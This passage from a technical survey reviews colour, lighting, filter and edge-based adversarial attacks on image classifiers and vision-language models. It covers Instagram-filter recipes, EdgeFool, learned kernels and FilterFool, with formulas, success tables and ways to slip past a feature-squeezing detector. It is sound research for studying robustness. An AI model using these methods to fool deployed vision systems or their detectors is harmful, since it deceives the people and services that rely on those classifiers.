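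The first targets were four versions of CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and labels a photograph with the text whose vector is closest. The test used 300 photographs and 80 possible labels. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, later used the same photographs and models for an attack with a coloured triangle of light. The models' accuracy was as follows:

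| Images | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Lamps placed at random | 71% | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Lamps placed by search | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Triangle of light placed by search | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

The row for random lamps is a control that most tests of colour attacks lack. Random relighting accounts for 26 of the 42 points that OpenAI's CLIP loses under the full attack, and 26 of the 51 that OpenCLIP loses. Some of this loss may come from changes other than lighting, because IC-Light redraws the picture and can alter details. The full attack also lowered the images' naturalness rating, as scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o on a four-point scale, from 3.65 to between 2.11 and 2.17.

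Liu, Ruan and colleagues then showed the relit photographs to models that answer in words: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, OpenFlamingo, two versions of BLIP-2, and InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.6 answered 64 per cent of questions correctly on the originals, 50 per cent with random lamps and 43 per cent with the lamps chosen by the search. For OpenFlamingo the figures were 45, 40 and 19 per cent. The researchers call this transfer, but they tested each model on images crafted using its own image encoder, so the attack had already used part of the model. The models are also several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would handle a change of light.

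*When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same older models to test wrinkles, which warp the picture and slightly change its brightness. The triangle of light in the table has nine settings for its place, size, shape and colour, and a genetic algorithm chooses them by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates. The triangle is half-transparent and covers a small area. It lowers accuracy much more than the lamps do, but it looks more like a coloured sticker than a photo filter, and its edges need not follow anything in the scene. But an attacker can produce it without editing the photograph. Zhao, Hu and colleagues built it from a torch, a sheet of coloured plastic and a cut-out template.

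## Popular photo-app filters chosen by evolutionary search

*Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni, 2021) builds its attacks from well-known Instagram filters. It uses a multi-objective evolutionary (MOE) search to find an order and a set of strengths for the filters that mislead the classifier. The attacks in the last section instead bend a curve or move a lamp until the classifier errs, so they may produce a look that no photo app offers. The same filters and settings are meant to work on most pictures, so that the attacker doesn't need a new search for each one. Baia's doctoral thesis, *One-for-Many* (2023), describes the method in more detail and extends it to single photographs and other kinds of model.

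### Five filters with two settings each

The original attack uses Python copies of five Instagram filters, not Instagram's own code. Clarendon brightens a picture and brings out its highlights. Juno raises saturation and adds warmth. Reyes brightens the picture and lowers saturation, which gives it a slightly old-fashioned look. Gingham also lowers saturation, and it darkens the highlights, which reduces contrast and gives a dusty feel. Lark brightens the picture by raising the exposure and reduces vibrance, a kind of saturation that mainly affects duller colours.

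Each filter f has two settings. Intensity scales the filter's own adjustments, such as how much contrast it adds. Strength, s, blends the filtered picture with the original:

x' = (1 − s) · x + s · f(x).

A strength of 0 returns the original and a strength of 1 gives the full effect. If a filter would raise a pixel value from 100 to 160, a strength of 0.25 raises it to 115. The next filter works on the result. Order matters because one filter may turn a pale sky pure white, and no later filter can recover the clouds.

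### How the search works

The attacker runs one search inside another. The outer search is a genetic algorithm with a population of ten recipes, each an ordered list of filters. To make a new recipe, it cuts two existing ones at the same point and joins the start of one to the end of the other. For example, cutting Clarendon–Juno–Reyes and Lark–Gingham–Juno after the first filter can give Clarendon–Gingham–Juno. Half the time, it also replaces one filter with another with random settings.

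The inner search keeps the filters fixed and tunes their settings, usually with an evolution strategy. It tries five slightly different versions of the settings θ, scores each, and moves towards those that did better:

θ ← θ + a · (F_1ε_1 + … + F_nε_n) / (nσ).

Here ε_i is the random noise behind version i, σ its scale, F_i the score and a the step size. For example, suppose a filter has a single strength of 0.8, with σ = 0.1 and a = 0.1. If two versions with strengths 0.9 and 0.7 score 0.6 and 0.5, the new strength is 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.5)/0.2 = 0.85. The formula estimates a slope from scores alone, so the attacker needs only the classifier's labels, not its gradients.

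The outer search looks for recipes that mislead the classifier on as many pictures as possible while the detector flags as few as possible. It ranks recipes without weighting these two objectives in advance. Suppose recipe A fails to mislead the classifier on 30 per cent of pictures and the detector flags 3 per cent, while the figures are 40 and 5 per cent for B and 25 and 10 per cent for C. B ranks below A because it is worse on both objectives. A and C share the top rank because each is better on one. The algorithm keeps the ten best of the old and new recipes, filling the last places from equally ranked recipes with those least like their neighbours. At the end, the attacker takes the recipe whose two percentages, considered together, are closest to zero, which here is C.

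### One recipe for many pictures

A universal attack applies the same operation to every image, such as adding one fixed noise pattern. An attacker can also reuse a filter recipe on new images without further queries, although it changes each picture differently because its effect depends on the colours already there.

Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni tested the idea on CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network used in earlier security research. They tuned the recipe on 200 images, in batches of 100, and then applied it to 9,800 others. The table compares three ways of choosing the settings, which are the evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and a random baseline. Detection rates are percentages of the images that fooled the network.

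| How the settings were chosen | Success, 200 tuning images | Success, 9,800 new images | Detected, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 70.0% | 63.7% | 3.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 68.5% | 63.8% | 3.4% |
| At random | 61.0% | 56.3% | 4.5% |

The recipe carries over well to new images, though it falls short of the "almost all" that the formal definition of a universal attack requires. Tuning the settings adds only about seven points to the random baseline. The choice of filters adds nothing here, because the attack never repeats a filter and a recipe of five therefore uses all five available. The search can vary only their order, which has 120 possibilities, and ten settings.

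Shorter recipes did worse, but success did not rise steadily with each added filter. With the evolution strategy, three filters succeeded on 46.5 per cent of the tuning images and four on 43.5 per cent. A fourth filter at low strength should do little harm, so the dip suggests that the result of a single search run depends a good deal on luck.

These experiments all used one small network and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Baia left for future work the search for filter recipes that work across several classifiers or image collections.

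### The detector and its threshold

The detector comes from *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017). It works like the one in the ColorFool tests, again with a threshold that about 5 per cent of clean images exceed. It makes three simplified copies of the image: one with colours cut to five bits, one after a 2-by-2 median filter, and one that averages similar patches from a wider area. For each copy, it sums the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities for the copy and for the original. The image's score is the largest of the three sums and can range from 0 to 2.

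Xu and colleagues report a detection threshold of 1.1402 for CIFAR-10. Baia says that the thesis takes its thresholds from their work, but gives 1.7547, which is far more lenient. If the classifier assigns a probability of 90 per cent to "horse" and 10 per cent to "deer", and the simplified copy reverses the two, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The lower threshold would catch this reversal, but the higher one would not. A different network may need a different threshold, but nobody fitted one to this network, so the detection rates of 3 to 5 per cent are probably too low.

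In the thesis, Baia acknowledges that other attacks succeed more often but argues for comparing only the successes that escape detection. Baia quotes results from Xu and colleagues for this comparison but doesn't multiply the success rate by the share that goes undetected, so the last column below gives that product. The eight-filter recipe comes from a follow-up paper, *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Baia, Milani and Poggioni, 2021).

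| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success | Detected, of successes | Successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85% | 20.8% | 67% |
| BIM | 92% | 55.0% | 41% |
| DeepFool | 98% | 77.4% | 22% |
| Five filters, new images | 63.7% | 3.5% | 61% |
| Eight filters, new images | 79.2% | 1.2% | 78% |

By this measure the five-filter recipe beats BIM and DeepFool but not FGSM, the simplest attack on the list. FGSM used changes of about 4 levels, against the stricter threshold and with no information about the detector, whereas the filter search used the detector's decisions as feedback. But the three noise attacks had white-box access and made a new change for every image. They were also tested on a different and stronger network, with only 100 images each. A comparison with universal noise would have been more relevant.

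### Recipes for single photographs

The thesis also searches for a separate recipe for each picture instead of a universal one. It adds the filters Hudson, Slumber, Stinson, Rise and Perpetua. Some of these overlay a tint or a gradient, such as Perpetua's fade from yellow to blue, so they can change the same colour differently in different parts of the picture. The search allows at most 1,610 queries per picture.

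Baia compared this version with ColorFool on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The transfer rates count only images that had already misled the seen classifier:

| Attack and seen classifier | On MobileNet-v1 | On VGG19 | On ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three filters, crafted on MobileNet-v1 | 64.6% | 51.7% | 52.9% |
| Three filters, crafted on VGG19 | 34.8% | 79.0% | 50.9% |
| Three filters, crafted on ResNet50 | 34.2% | 48.3% | 76.8% |
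| Six filters, crafted on MobileNet-v1 | 90.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Six filters, crafted on VGG19 | 49.1% | 95.9% | 65.5% |
| Six filters, crafted on ResNet50 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 95.6% |
| ColorFool, crafted on MobileNet-v1 | 92.3% | 21.5% | 11.3% |
| ColorFool, crafted on VGG19 | 36.3% | 91.1% | 12.3% |
| ColorFool, crafted on ResNet50 | 48.6% | 44.3% | 76.7% |

The average transfer rate is 45.5 per cent with three filters and 61.8 per cent with six, compared with 29.1 per cent for ColorFool. When ResNet50 is the seen classifier, however, three filters and ColorFool mislead it equally often, and ColorFool's images transfer slightly better on average.

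Much of the difference probably comes from how far each attack pushes images past the decision boundary. After ColorFool, the original label is typically second, and it drops out of the classifier's top five for only about 1 per cent of images. Six filters push it out of the top five for 31 to 40 per cent. Unlike ColorFool, the filter attack starts with every change at full strength, and its score does not reward smaller changes.

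The score in this version is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not. Until a recipe succeeds, every candidate scores 0, so there are no differences in score to guide the evolution strategy, and the attacker is in effect trying recipes at random. The universal search avoids this problem because its score is the share of many images whose labels change, which can improve gradually.

Baia also tried IFRNet, a network trained to remove Instagram filters from photographs, as a defence. After IFRNet processed them, 71 to 74 per cent of the six-filter images still misled the classifier, compared with 37 to 46 per cent of ColorFool's images. IFRNet was trained on photographs with one filter each, which may be why it cannot undo several filters applied together. It may also introduce errors, but the thesis gives no figure for unaltered photographs passed through it.

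### Faces and other models

*Lie to Me* (Baia, Biondi and colleagues, 2022) uses the filters to protect people from software that reads emotions in faces. It replaces the detector objective with structural similarity (SSIM) to keep the face close to the original. On 80 faces that the software had read correctly, combinations of three, four and five filters changed the detected emotion 91, 94 and 96 per cent of the time. Only some happy and fearful faces kept their labels.

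As a control, the thesis also reports a search over only the choice and order of filters, with every filter left at its default settings. The rates were 85, 90 and 95 per cent. With five filters, tuning the settings therefore succeeded on only one more face out of 80, although it used many more queries. It helped more with three filters. Default filters evidently account for much of the attack's success here, as long as the attacker can choose among them for each face.

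The same search can degrade object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. On 400 photographs, the search used five filters and at most 490 queries, and lowered the accuracy score of YOLOv3 from 0.32 to 0.19 and that of DETR, a newer detector, from 0.44 to 0.21. Images made to fool DETR lowered YOLOv3's score to 0.22, nearly as much as attacking YOLOv3 directly.

Baia's last target was a model that labels the activity in a photograph and generates a sentence explaining the label. The attack aimed to change the label but keep the explanation similar. Random filtering succeeded on 23 per cent of images, while a search guided by the similarity of the explanations succeeded on 63 per cent. A version of ColorFool adapted to this task reached 65 per cent.

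### Random filters and recent classifiers

*GLoFool* (Agarla and Cavallaro, 2024) uses random trials instead of evolutionary search. Each trial applies six ordinary adjustments (contrast, saturation, a tone curve, sharpening, vibrance and sepia) in random order and at random strengths, then divides the picture into regions and shifts the colour of each by a random amount. The largest permitted shift grows with each trial, and there are at most 1,500 trials. GLoFool-T, the version built for transfer, keeps the third successful image instead of the first.

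GLoFool-T images crafted on ResNet18 misled that network 99.6 per cent of the time. They misled ConvNeXt-L, a much stronger convolutional network, only 7.7 per cent of the time, and the vision transformer DeiT-B 14.9 per cent. As in the ColorFool tests, images transfer far better from the stronger classifier to the weaker. Those crafted on ConvNeXt-L misled it 90.6 per cent of the time, and also misled ResNet18 in 65.7 per cent of cases, Inception-v3 in 56.0 per cent and DeiT-B in 48.3 per cent. GLoFool recolours separate regions of an image, which goes beyond what a photo filter does.

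### Possible edits and likely ones

The main attraction of Baia's approach is that anyone with a photo app could make similar pictures, so a website that rejected every filtered photo would turn away many innocent users. The edits may still be unusual, since few people apply five or more filters to one photo, and the settings may not be ones anyone would choose for their looks.

The follow-up to the universal attack shows that stacking filters can harm image quality. Going from five filters to eight raised success on new images from 71.9 to 79.2 per cent, with nearly all of the gain coming from the sixth filter. Baia, Milani and Poggioni had added image quality as a third objective, measured by a network that learns to reproduce clean images and reproduces unusual ones less accurately. They report that some results still looked "dull and sandblasted" and that the network's score did not reflect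 this well enough.

They chose that network because the standard quality scores, including NIMA and NIQE, did not clearly track the changes that filters make. The thesis nevertheless uses NIMA and NIQE to argue that its ImageNet pictures are as good as the originals. The six-filter versions even score as more natural than the untouched photographs on NIQE, which suggests that the earlier doubts were justified.

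If an altered face must have a structural similarity (SSIM) score of at least 0.8 against the original to count as a success, the success rate of five filters falls from 96 to 75 per cent, and three filters do just as well. SSIM is itself an imperfect measure of what people notice.

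## Sharpening and edge filters: EdgeFool and a single small convolution

Sharpening makes a photograph's edges and texture stand out without shifting its colours. An attacker can use it to hide changes in texture the picture already contains, such as bark, fur or fabric. *EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) trains a small neural network to do this. *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) uses a much simpler edge filter, with as few as nine weights for each colour channel.

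### A smooth layer and a detail layer

Detail enhancement first smooths the photograph into a base layer, which keeps the large shapes and strong edges. Subtracting the base from the original leaves a detail layer with the fine texture. The last step amplifies the detail layer and adds it back to the base.

EdgeFool uses a smoothing filter from Xu, Lu and colleagues (2011), in *Image Smoothing via L0 Gradient Minimization*. For an original image I, the filter looks for the image S that minimises

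Σ (S_p − I_p)² + λ · C(S),

where p runs over the pixels and C(S) is the number of pixels that differ from the next one across or down. A strong edge adds no more to this count than a faint one, so the filter flattens faint texture and keeps strong edges. Here is a row of eight pixels with λ = 500:

| Layer | Lightness of the eight pixels |
|---|---|
| Original | 50, 52, 48, 50, 80, 82, 78, 80 |
| Base | 50, 50, 50, 50, 80, 80, 80, 80 |
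| Detail | 0, +2, −2, 0, 0, +2, −2, 0 |
| Base plus three times the detail | 50, 56, 44, 50, 80, 86, 74, 80 |

Keeping all seven differences would cost 3,500. Keeping only the large one costs 500, plus 16 for the flattened texture.

Farbman, Fattal and colleagues, in *Edge-Preserving Decompositions for Multi-Scale Tone and Detail Manipulation*, explain why the base should neither blur nor sharpen an edge. Either error leaves part of the edge in the detail layer, and amplifying that layer then produces halos or "gradient reversals", where a transition from dark to light briefly gets darker. For example, the filter above turns a soft edge of 20, 40, 60, 80 into 30, 30, 70, 70. Tripling the detail gives 0, 60, 40, 100, so the third pixel is darker than the second.

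*Image Smoothing via Unsupervised Learning* (2018) reports noticeable reversals when this filter sharpens edges that were out of focus. Xu and colleagues add a step to counter over-sharpening before they use the filter to enhance detail. The EdgeFool paper does not mention such a step.

### How EdgeFool works

EdgeFool's network learns to imitate the smoothing filter. Its layers are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over the image and replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Seven layers use 3-by-3 kernels, some with inputs spaced up to 32 pixels apart, and an eighth combines the results into a smooth image. The network has about 32,000 weights.

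The attacker trains the network on the photograph under attack, using a two-part loss:

10 · ‖I_s − I_g‖² + (z_y − max z_i), where the maximum runs over all labels i other than y.

The first part of the loss compares the network's smooth image I_s with the filter's output I_g. The second is the logit gap from ACE's loss, computed on the enhanced image with y as the original label. Training stops once the classifier is wrong and the squared difference between I_s and I_g falls below 0.0005. If that difference is an average over pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the two smooth images differ by about 6 levels on the 0–255 scale.

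The enhancement takes place in the Lab colour space and changes only the lightness L. With L_s for the lightness of the base and L_d for the detail, the new lightness is

L' = 100 · f((L_s − 56)/100, 1) + 56 + 100 · f(L_d/100, 15),

where f(a, b) = 1/(1 + e^(−ab)) − 0.5.

The function f is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. Farbman and colleagues use one to avoid the hard clipping that strong amplification would otherwise cause. The curve boosts faint texture the most relative to its size. With EdgeFool's settings, a detail of 1 unit of lightness becomes 3.7 units, 5 becomes 17.9 and 20 becomes 45.3.

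As printed, the formula would also compress the base layer's range from 0–100 to 42–67, leaving a flat grey picture. Farbman and colleagues normalise their curve as well as shifting it, and the EdgeFool paper probably omits the normalising factor. Scaling the curve so that an input of 0.5 gives 0.5 leaves the base almost unchanged and does not alter the boosts given above.

The attack works through small errors in the smooth layer. If the network makes a pixel in that layer one unit too light, the detail there becomes one unit too dark, and the boost lowers the final value by about 2.7 units. The loss limits the total size of these errors but does not confine them to textured areas. An EdgeFool image can therefore contain amplified adversarial noise as well as amplified detail.

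EdgeFool leaves the two colour channels unchanged, so it cannot turn a dog purple as ColorFool can. But strong changes to lightness alone can alter how colours look, as Farbman and colleagues observed with their editing tool. The EdgeFool paper leaves a formal test with human raters to future work.

### Sharpened images on unseen classifiers

In their first tests, Shamsabadi and colleagues report a success rate above 99 per cent on ResNet50 and a transfer rate of 52 per cent on AlexNet. These figures probably refer to private scenes, because the hue-shift rates beside them match that collection. The later FilterFool comparison gives the following rates for 3,000 ImageNet photographs:

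| EdgeFool, crafted on | On ResNet50 | On ResNet18 | On AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 98.1% | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| ResNet18 | 27.8% | 98.9% | 51.0% |
| AlexNet | 27.2% | 33.3% | 99.5% |

EdgeFool images crafted on ResNet50 transfer to ResNet18 about as well as ColorFool's, and to AlexNet somewhat less well. The hue shift transfers better to both. LL-FGSM, which is norm-bounded, transfers better than EdgeFool to ResNet18 but not to AlexNet.

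Ordinary sharpening may account for much of this transfer. Shamsabadi and colleagues also applied the same kind of detail enhancement without adversarial training, and it changed ResNet50's label on 29 per cent of the photographs. EdgeFool images crafted on the other two networks changed it slightly less often, on 27.8 and 27.2 per cent. The comparison is not exact, because EdgeFool's network only approximates the smoothing filter and may sharpen less. Still, adversarial training does not visibly help against ResNet50 when the attacker crafts the images on another network. It clearly helps against the classifier used to craft the images, where it raises success from 29 to 98.1 per cent.

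Most of the errors are also mild. ResNet50's five highest-scoring labels include the correct one for 84.0 per cent of EdgeFool images, compared with 90.6 per cent of the originals. Of 390 dog photographs, 351 were labelled as another breed. When Shamsabadi and colleagues merged the 1,000 labels into 11 broad groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, only 37.4 per cent of the images moved to a different group.

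### Fine detail under a median filter

EdgeFool's success rates on each seen classifier after the usual clean-up steps were:

| Defence | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| 7 bits | 96.6% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| 5 bits | 80.6% | 86.1% | 95.9% |
| 3 bits | 56.0% | 63.3% | 82.0% |
| Median 2×2 | 39.7% | 46.1% | 58.5% |
| Median 3×3 | 43.3% | 48.3% | 59.8% |
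| Median 5×5 | 49.0% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| JPEG 100 | 69.1% | 75.6% | 88.8% |
| JPEG 75 | 51.9% | 58.6% | 79.5% |
| JPEG 50 | 51.2% | 56.3% | 74.9% |
| JPEG 25 | 51.6% | 58.1% | 71.4% |

Median filtering hurts EdgeFool most. On ResNet50, BIM's small noise survives the two smaller median-filter windows better than EdgeFool's changes do. After JPEG compression at quality 50, EdgeFool does better than BIM but worse than ColorFool and LL-FGSM.

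These results limit the FilterFool paper's general claim that content-based attacks withstand clean-up better because their changes have low spatial frequency. Recolouring makes low-frequency changes, but EdgeFool places much of its change in fine detail, even though it follows the content of the picture.

The EdgeFool paper also tries a detector like the one in the ColorFool tests, which again flags 5 per cent of clean images. On ImageNet with ResNet50, it caught these shares of the adversarial images:

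| Attack | 4 bits | 7 bits | Median 2×2 | Median 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 24% | 10% | 40% | 31% |
| P-FGSM | 45% | 1% | 95% | 98% |
| DeepFool | 48% | 11% | 62% | 55% |
| SparseFool | 13% | 12% | 42% | 9% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99% | 88% | 99% | 92% |
| Hue shift | 11% | 14% | 14% | 9% |
| EdgeFool | 4% | 3% | 32% | 13% |

With reduced bit depth, the detector flags a smaller share of EdgeFool images than of clean ones. With the smallest median window, it flags about a third of EdgeFool images, more than twice the share for the hue shift. A defender who can use only one simple test for sharpened images should therefore choose that window.

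### Edges in place of gradients

EdgeFool needs the classifier's gradient for every photograph. Warnecke and Rieck asked whether an ordinary edge filter could replace the gradient. Their idea came from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision. Earlier researchers had found that these maps look much like an edge detector's output, and others had proved that some saliency maps equal the gradient under certain conditions. If both findings hold, an attacker could find pixels worth changing without access to the classifier.

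They first tried the Sobel filter, a classic edge detector. At each pixel it measures the difference between left and right, d_x, and between top and bottom, d_y, and returns the edge strength √(d_x² + d_y²). The attacker multiplies this strength by a number μ and adds the result to the image or subtracts it. At a vertical edge between values of 100 and 150, the strength is 200, so subtracting with μ = 0.1 darkens the pixel by 20 levels.

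Subtracting the edges worked only slightly better than adding them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that edges approximate the gradient, because steps along and against the gradient should have opposite effects on the original label's score. Edge strength is never negative, so it can at best indicate where a classifier is sensitive, but not whether to raise or lower a pixel's value.

Subtracting random noise from the picture worked about as well as the Sobel attack at the same overall size of change. It did better on VGG-13, equally well on ResNet50 and slightly worse on Inception-v3. Warnecke and Rieck caution that the noise changes every pixel, while the edge attack leaves large areas unchanged. Still, the test provides no evidence that edges are a particularly effective place to attack.

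### One learned kernel

Warnecke and Rieck then let the attacker learn the filter. For each colour channel, they look for a kernel k that minimises

−Σ J(x + x ∗ k, y) + λ‖k‖_2².

Here x ∗ k is the convolution of the photograph x with the kernel, J is the classifier's loss for its original label y, and the sum runs over a set of training photographs. The second term keeps the weights small, which keeps the change small. Learning the kernel requires white-box access to a classifier. The attacker can then apply the kernel to any new photograph in a single pass, with no further gradients or queries.

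One 3-by-3 kernel for each of three channels gives 27 weights in total, while an earlier attack trained whole networks with 3.4 to 233.7 million parameters for the same job. Using several kernels in parallel would not help, because adding their outputs gives the same result as one kernel with the summed weights.

The kernel for ResNet50's first colour channel resembles the Laplacian of Gaussian, a standard kernel for finding edges and small spots. Both appear here with the central weight scaled to −1:

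| Learned for ResNet50 | Laplacian of Gaussian |
|---|---|
| −0.54, 0.80, −0.53 | −0.25, 0.50, −0.25 |
| 0.80, −1.00, 0.80 | 0.50, −1.00, 0.50 |
| −0.51, 0.81, −0.53 | −0.25, 0.50, −0.25 |

The learned weights add up to only 0.1, so the kernel responds weakly to an even patch. It responds most to a fine checkerboard, where every pixel differs from those beside it. It multiplies the strength of that pattern by 6.3, and that of stripes one pixel wide by about 1.1. Of these three patterns, the Laplacian of Gaussian responds only to the checkerboard. The learned kernel therefore acts mainly on the highest spatial frequency an image can hold, whereas most photo filters make broad colour changes.

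### A change of 20 decibels

Warnecke and Rieck measure the size of the change by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common measure of image compression. If r is the root-mean-square change, meaning the square root of the average squared change in a pixel value, then

PSNR = 20 · log10(255/r),

in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a smaller change. A PSNR of 20 dB corresponds to about 25 levels and 30 dB to about 8. PSNR is thus the l_2 distance in another unit, and it has the same weakness as a guide to what people see.

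In its introduction, *Almost for Free* calls the changes "hardly noticeable" at a PSNR above 20 dB. Noise within 16/255, the loosest limit in common use, always keeps the PSNR at 24 dB or higher, so a change at 20 dB is larger on average than any such noise. In tests by Sen and colleagues, people typically noticed even a uniform shift of the panda photograph at less than 10 levels.

Later in their paper, Warnecke and Rieck describe the 20 dB changes, which they use for their main results, as "more visible", with blurring in spots. They call the 30 dB changes imperceptible. This is more plausible, since 30 dB is about the size of FGSM noise at 8/255, but they did not test it with human raters.

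### Success rates and training photographs

Warnecke and Rieck tested the attacks on VGG-13, ResNet50 and Inception-v3. They took 10,000 ImageNet-style photographs, kept 5,000 for testing and used up to 3,000 of the rest to learn the kernels. On VGG-13, the Sobel attack succeeded on 27 per cent of images, while a kernel learned from 100 photographs succeeded on 56 per cent. With 1,000 photographs, the learned kernel succeeded about twice as often as the Sobel filter on ResNet50 and three times as often on Inception-v3. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 photographs helped less. Kernels of 5 by 5 did better than smaller ones, especially with few training photographs.

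The overall success rate is uncertain because the paper gives different figures without explaining why they differ. For 3-by-3 kernels, the abstract gives 30 to 80 per cent and the introduction gives 45 to 94 per cent, while the conclusion gives rates above 90 per cent.

The wrong labels are also surprisingly concentrated in a few classes. With a 5-by-5 kernel for ResNet50 at 30 dB, 39.1 per cent of the successful images received the label "window screen". The kernel may leave a fine mesh over the picture that the classifier labels as a window screen. At 20 dB the most common wrong labels were "swing", with 20.1 per cent, and "mountain bike", with 10.4 per cent.

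### Transfer of the kernel

The next table gives each kernel's success rate as a percentage of the rate for the kernel trained on the tested network. A kernel at 100 per cent succeeded as often as the network's own kernel, but both may still fail on many photographs.

| Kernel trained on | VGG-13, 20 dB | ResNet50, 20 dB | Inception-v3, 20 dB | VGG-13, 30 dB | ResNet50, 30 dB | Inception-v3, 30 dB |
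|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 100% | 102% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 102% |
| ResNet50 | 93% | 100% | 82% | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| Inception-v3 | 86% | 69% | 100% | 91% | 75% | 100% |

If ResNet50's own kernel succeeded on 60 per cent of photographs, for example, the Inception-v3 kernel's relative rate of 69 per cent would mean that it succeeded on about 41 per cent of them. The VGG-13 kernel reached 102 per cent on ResNet50, probably because it changed the images slightly more (its PSNR was 19.9 dB, compared with 20.3 dB for ResNet50's own kernel).

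Warnecke and Rieck also report that the Inception-v3 kernel misled ResNet50 almost three times as often as it misled Inception-v3. Even if ResNet50's own kernel always succeeded, the rates in the table would then imply a success rate of only about a quarter on Inception-v3, which is below the ranges given in the abstract and the introduction.

They attribute the good transfer to the kernel's small size, because so few weights can hardly encode features specific to one network. The ResNet50 kernel at 30 dB is an exception, losing about half its relative success on the other two networks. At 20 dB the change is large enough to disrupt networks in general, and random noise of similar size alone causes VGG-13 to misclassify more than a quarter of the photographs. Some of the apparent transfer at that strength may therefore have little to do with the kernel's training.

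Warnecke and Rieck present the kernel as a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve with very little effort, and accept that it cannot compete with more elaborate attacks. They did not test it against any defence. A median filter or JPEG compression would probably weaken it considerably, because it acts mainly on fine pixel-to-pixel patterns.

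## FilterFool: learning to imitate a chosen filter

EdgeFool can only sharpen a photograph. FilterFool, the attack from *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, extends the idea to any filter the attacker picks. It also adds a loss to prevent the classifier from merely confusing similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier. Shamsabadi and colleagues report that it misleads ResNet50 almost every time. It succeeds much less often on classifiers it was not trained against, and much of that success seems to come from the filter rather than the training.

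### Learning the difference a filter makes

The attacker first runs the target filter on the photograph I and gets a filtered image I_e. Subtracting the original leaves the residual,

δ_e = I_e − I,

which records how far the filter raised or lowered each pixel value. In the darkened photograph described earlier, a pixel that went from 64 to 16 has a residual of −48.

A small convolutional network then takes the photograph and outputs a perturbation δ, and the adversarial image is I + δ. The structure loss measures how far δ is from the residual, and the semantic adversarial loss measures how strongly the classifier still predicts the original kind of label. In each round, the attacker adds the two losses, passes the gradient back through the fixed classifier into the small network, and adjusts the network's weights. This requires white-box access to the seen classifier. The network must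 also be trained again for every photograph, because it learns to alter only that one.

The network has the same layout as EdgeFool's but outputs the pixel changes directly instead of a smoothed picture. The target filter runs only once, before training, so the attacker never needs its gradient. In principle, the target could be a phone app's filter whose workings the attacker does not know.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tried four filters:

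| Target filter | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear detail enhancement | Adds α times the detail layer to the photograph, with α from 0.1 to 10 | Texture 2 levels above its surroundings rises to 4 at α = 1 and 12 at α = 5 |
| Non-linear detail enhancement | Boosts detail in lightness with EdgeFool's S-shaped curve | Texture of 1 unit becomes 3.7 units |
| Log transformation | Spreads out dark values and squeezes bright ones together | In one common form, 64 becomes 82 and 192 becomes 206 |
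| Gamma correction | Raises each value to the power 1/γ, with γ from 0.1 to 10 | 64 becomes 16 at γ = 0.5 and 193 at γ = 5 |

The official code, smartcameras' *FilterFool*, offers all of these except linear detail enhancement.

### The structure loss

The structure loss combines squared error with SSIM, the structural similarity score:

L_str = mean of (δ − δ_e)² + η · (1 − SSIM(δ, δ_e)), with η = 0.01.

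Here SSIM compares the two perturbations, not the two finished pictures. It is a product of three fractions,

SSIM = [2μμ_e / (μ² + μ_e²)] · [2σσ_e / (σ² + σ_e²)] · [cov / (σσ_e)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the learned perturbation, μ_e and σ_e are those of the residual, and cov is the covariance between them. Small constants, left out here, keep the fractions stable when the numbers are near zero. The first fraction compares average brightness, the next compares contrast, and the last compares the pattern.

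Shamsabadi and colleagues added the SSIM term because squared error alone can leave artefacts in smooth areas. To see the term's effect, suppose the filter changes a row of four pixels by −40, −60, −40 and −60 levels. Each perturbation below differs from these changes by exactly 4 levels at every pixel, so they all have the same squared error. The last column gives the full structure loss for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

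| Learned perturbation | Kind of error | SSIM | Structure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −36, −56, −36, −56 | Even shift | 0.997 | 0.0003 |
| −36, −64, −44, −56 | Speckle | 0.926 | 0.0010 |
| −44, −56, −44, −56 | Flattened pattern | 0.882 | 0.0014 |

The loss therefore favours errors that a viewer would see as a slightly stronger or weaker filter over errors that look like noise.

Training stops when the image misleads the classifier and the structure loss has fallen below a threshold, or after 3,000 rounds. The threshold is 0.0005 for gamma correction, 0.003 for the log transformation and 0.04 for detail enhancement. On the scale of the table, only the even shift would meet the gamma threshold. All three would meet the log threshold, which would allow an average error of up to about 14 levels, close to the loosest limit in common use for norm-bounded noise. The detail enhancement threshold would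 allow an error of over 40 levels. The images match the filter much more closely than that, so either the loss falls well below the threshold in practice or that filter uses another scale.

The finished images have an average SSIM of 0.97 to 0.99 with the plainly filtered photographs, depending on the filter and the classifier. Comparing the perturbations alone is a harder test, and those averages range from 0.96 to 1.00 after rounding. A panel of observers usually saw no difference either.

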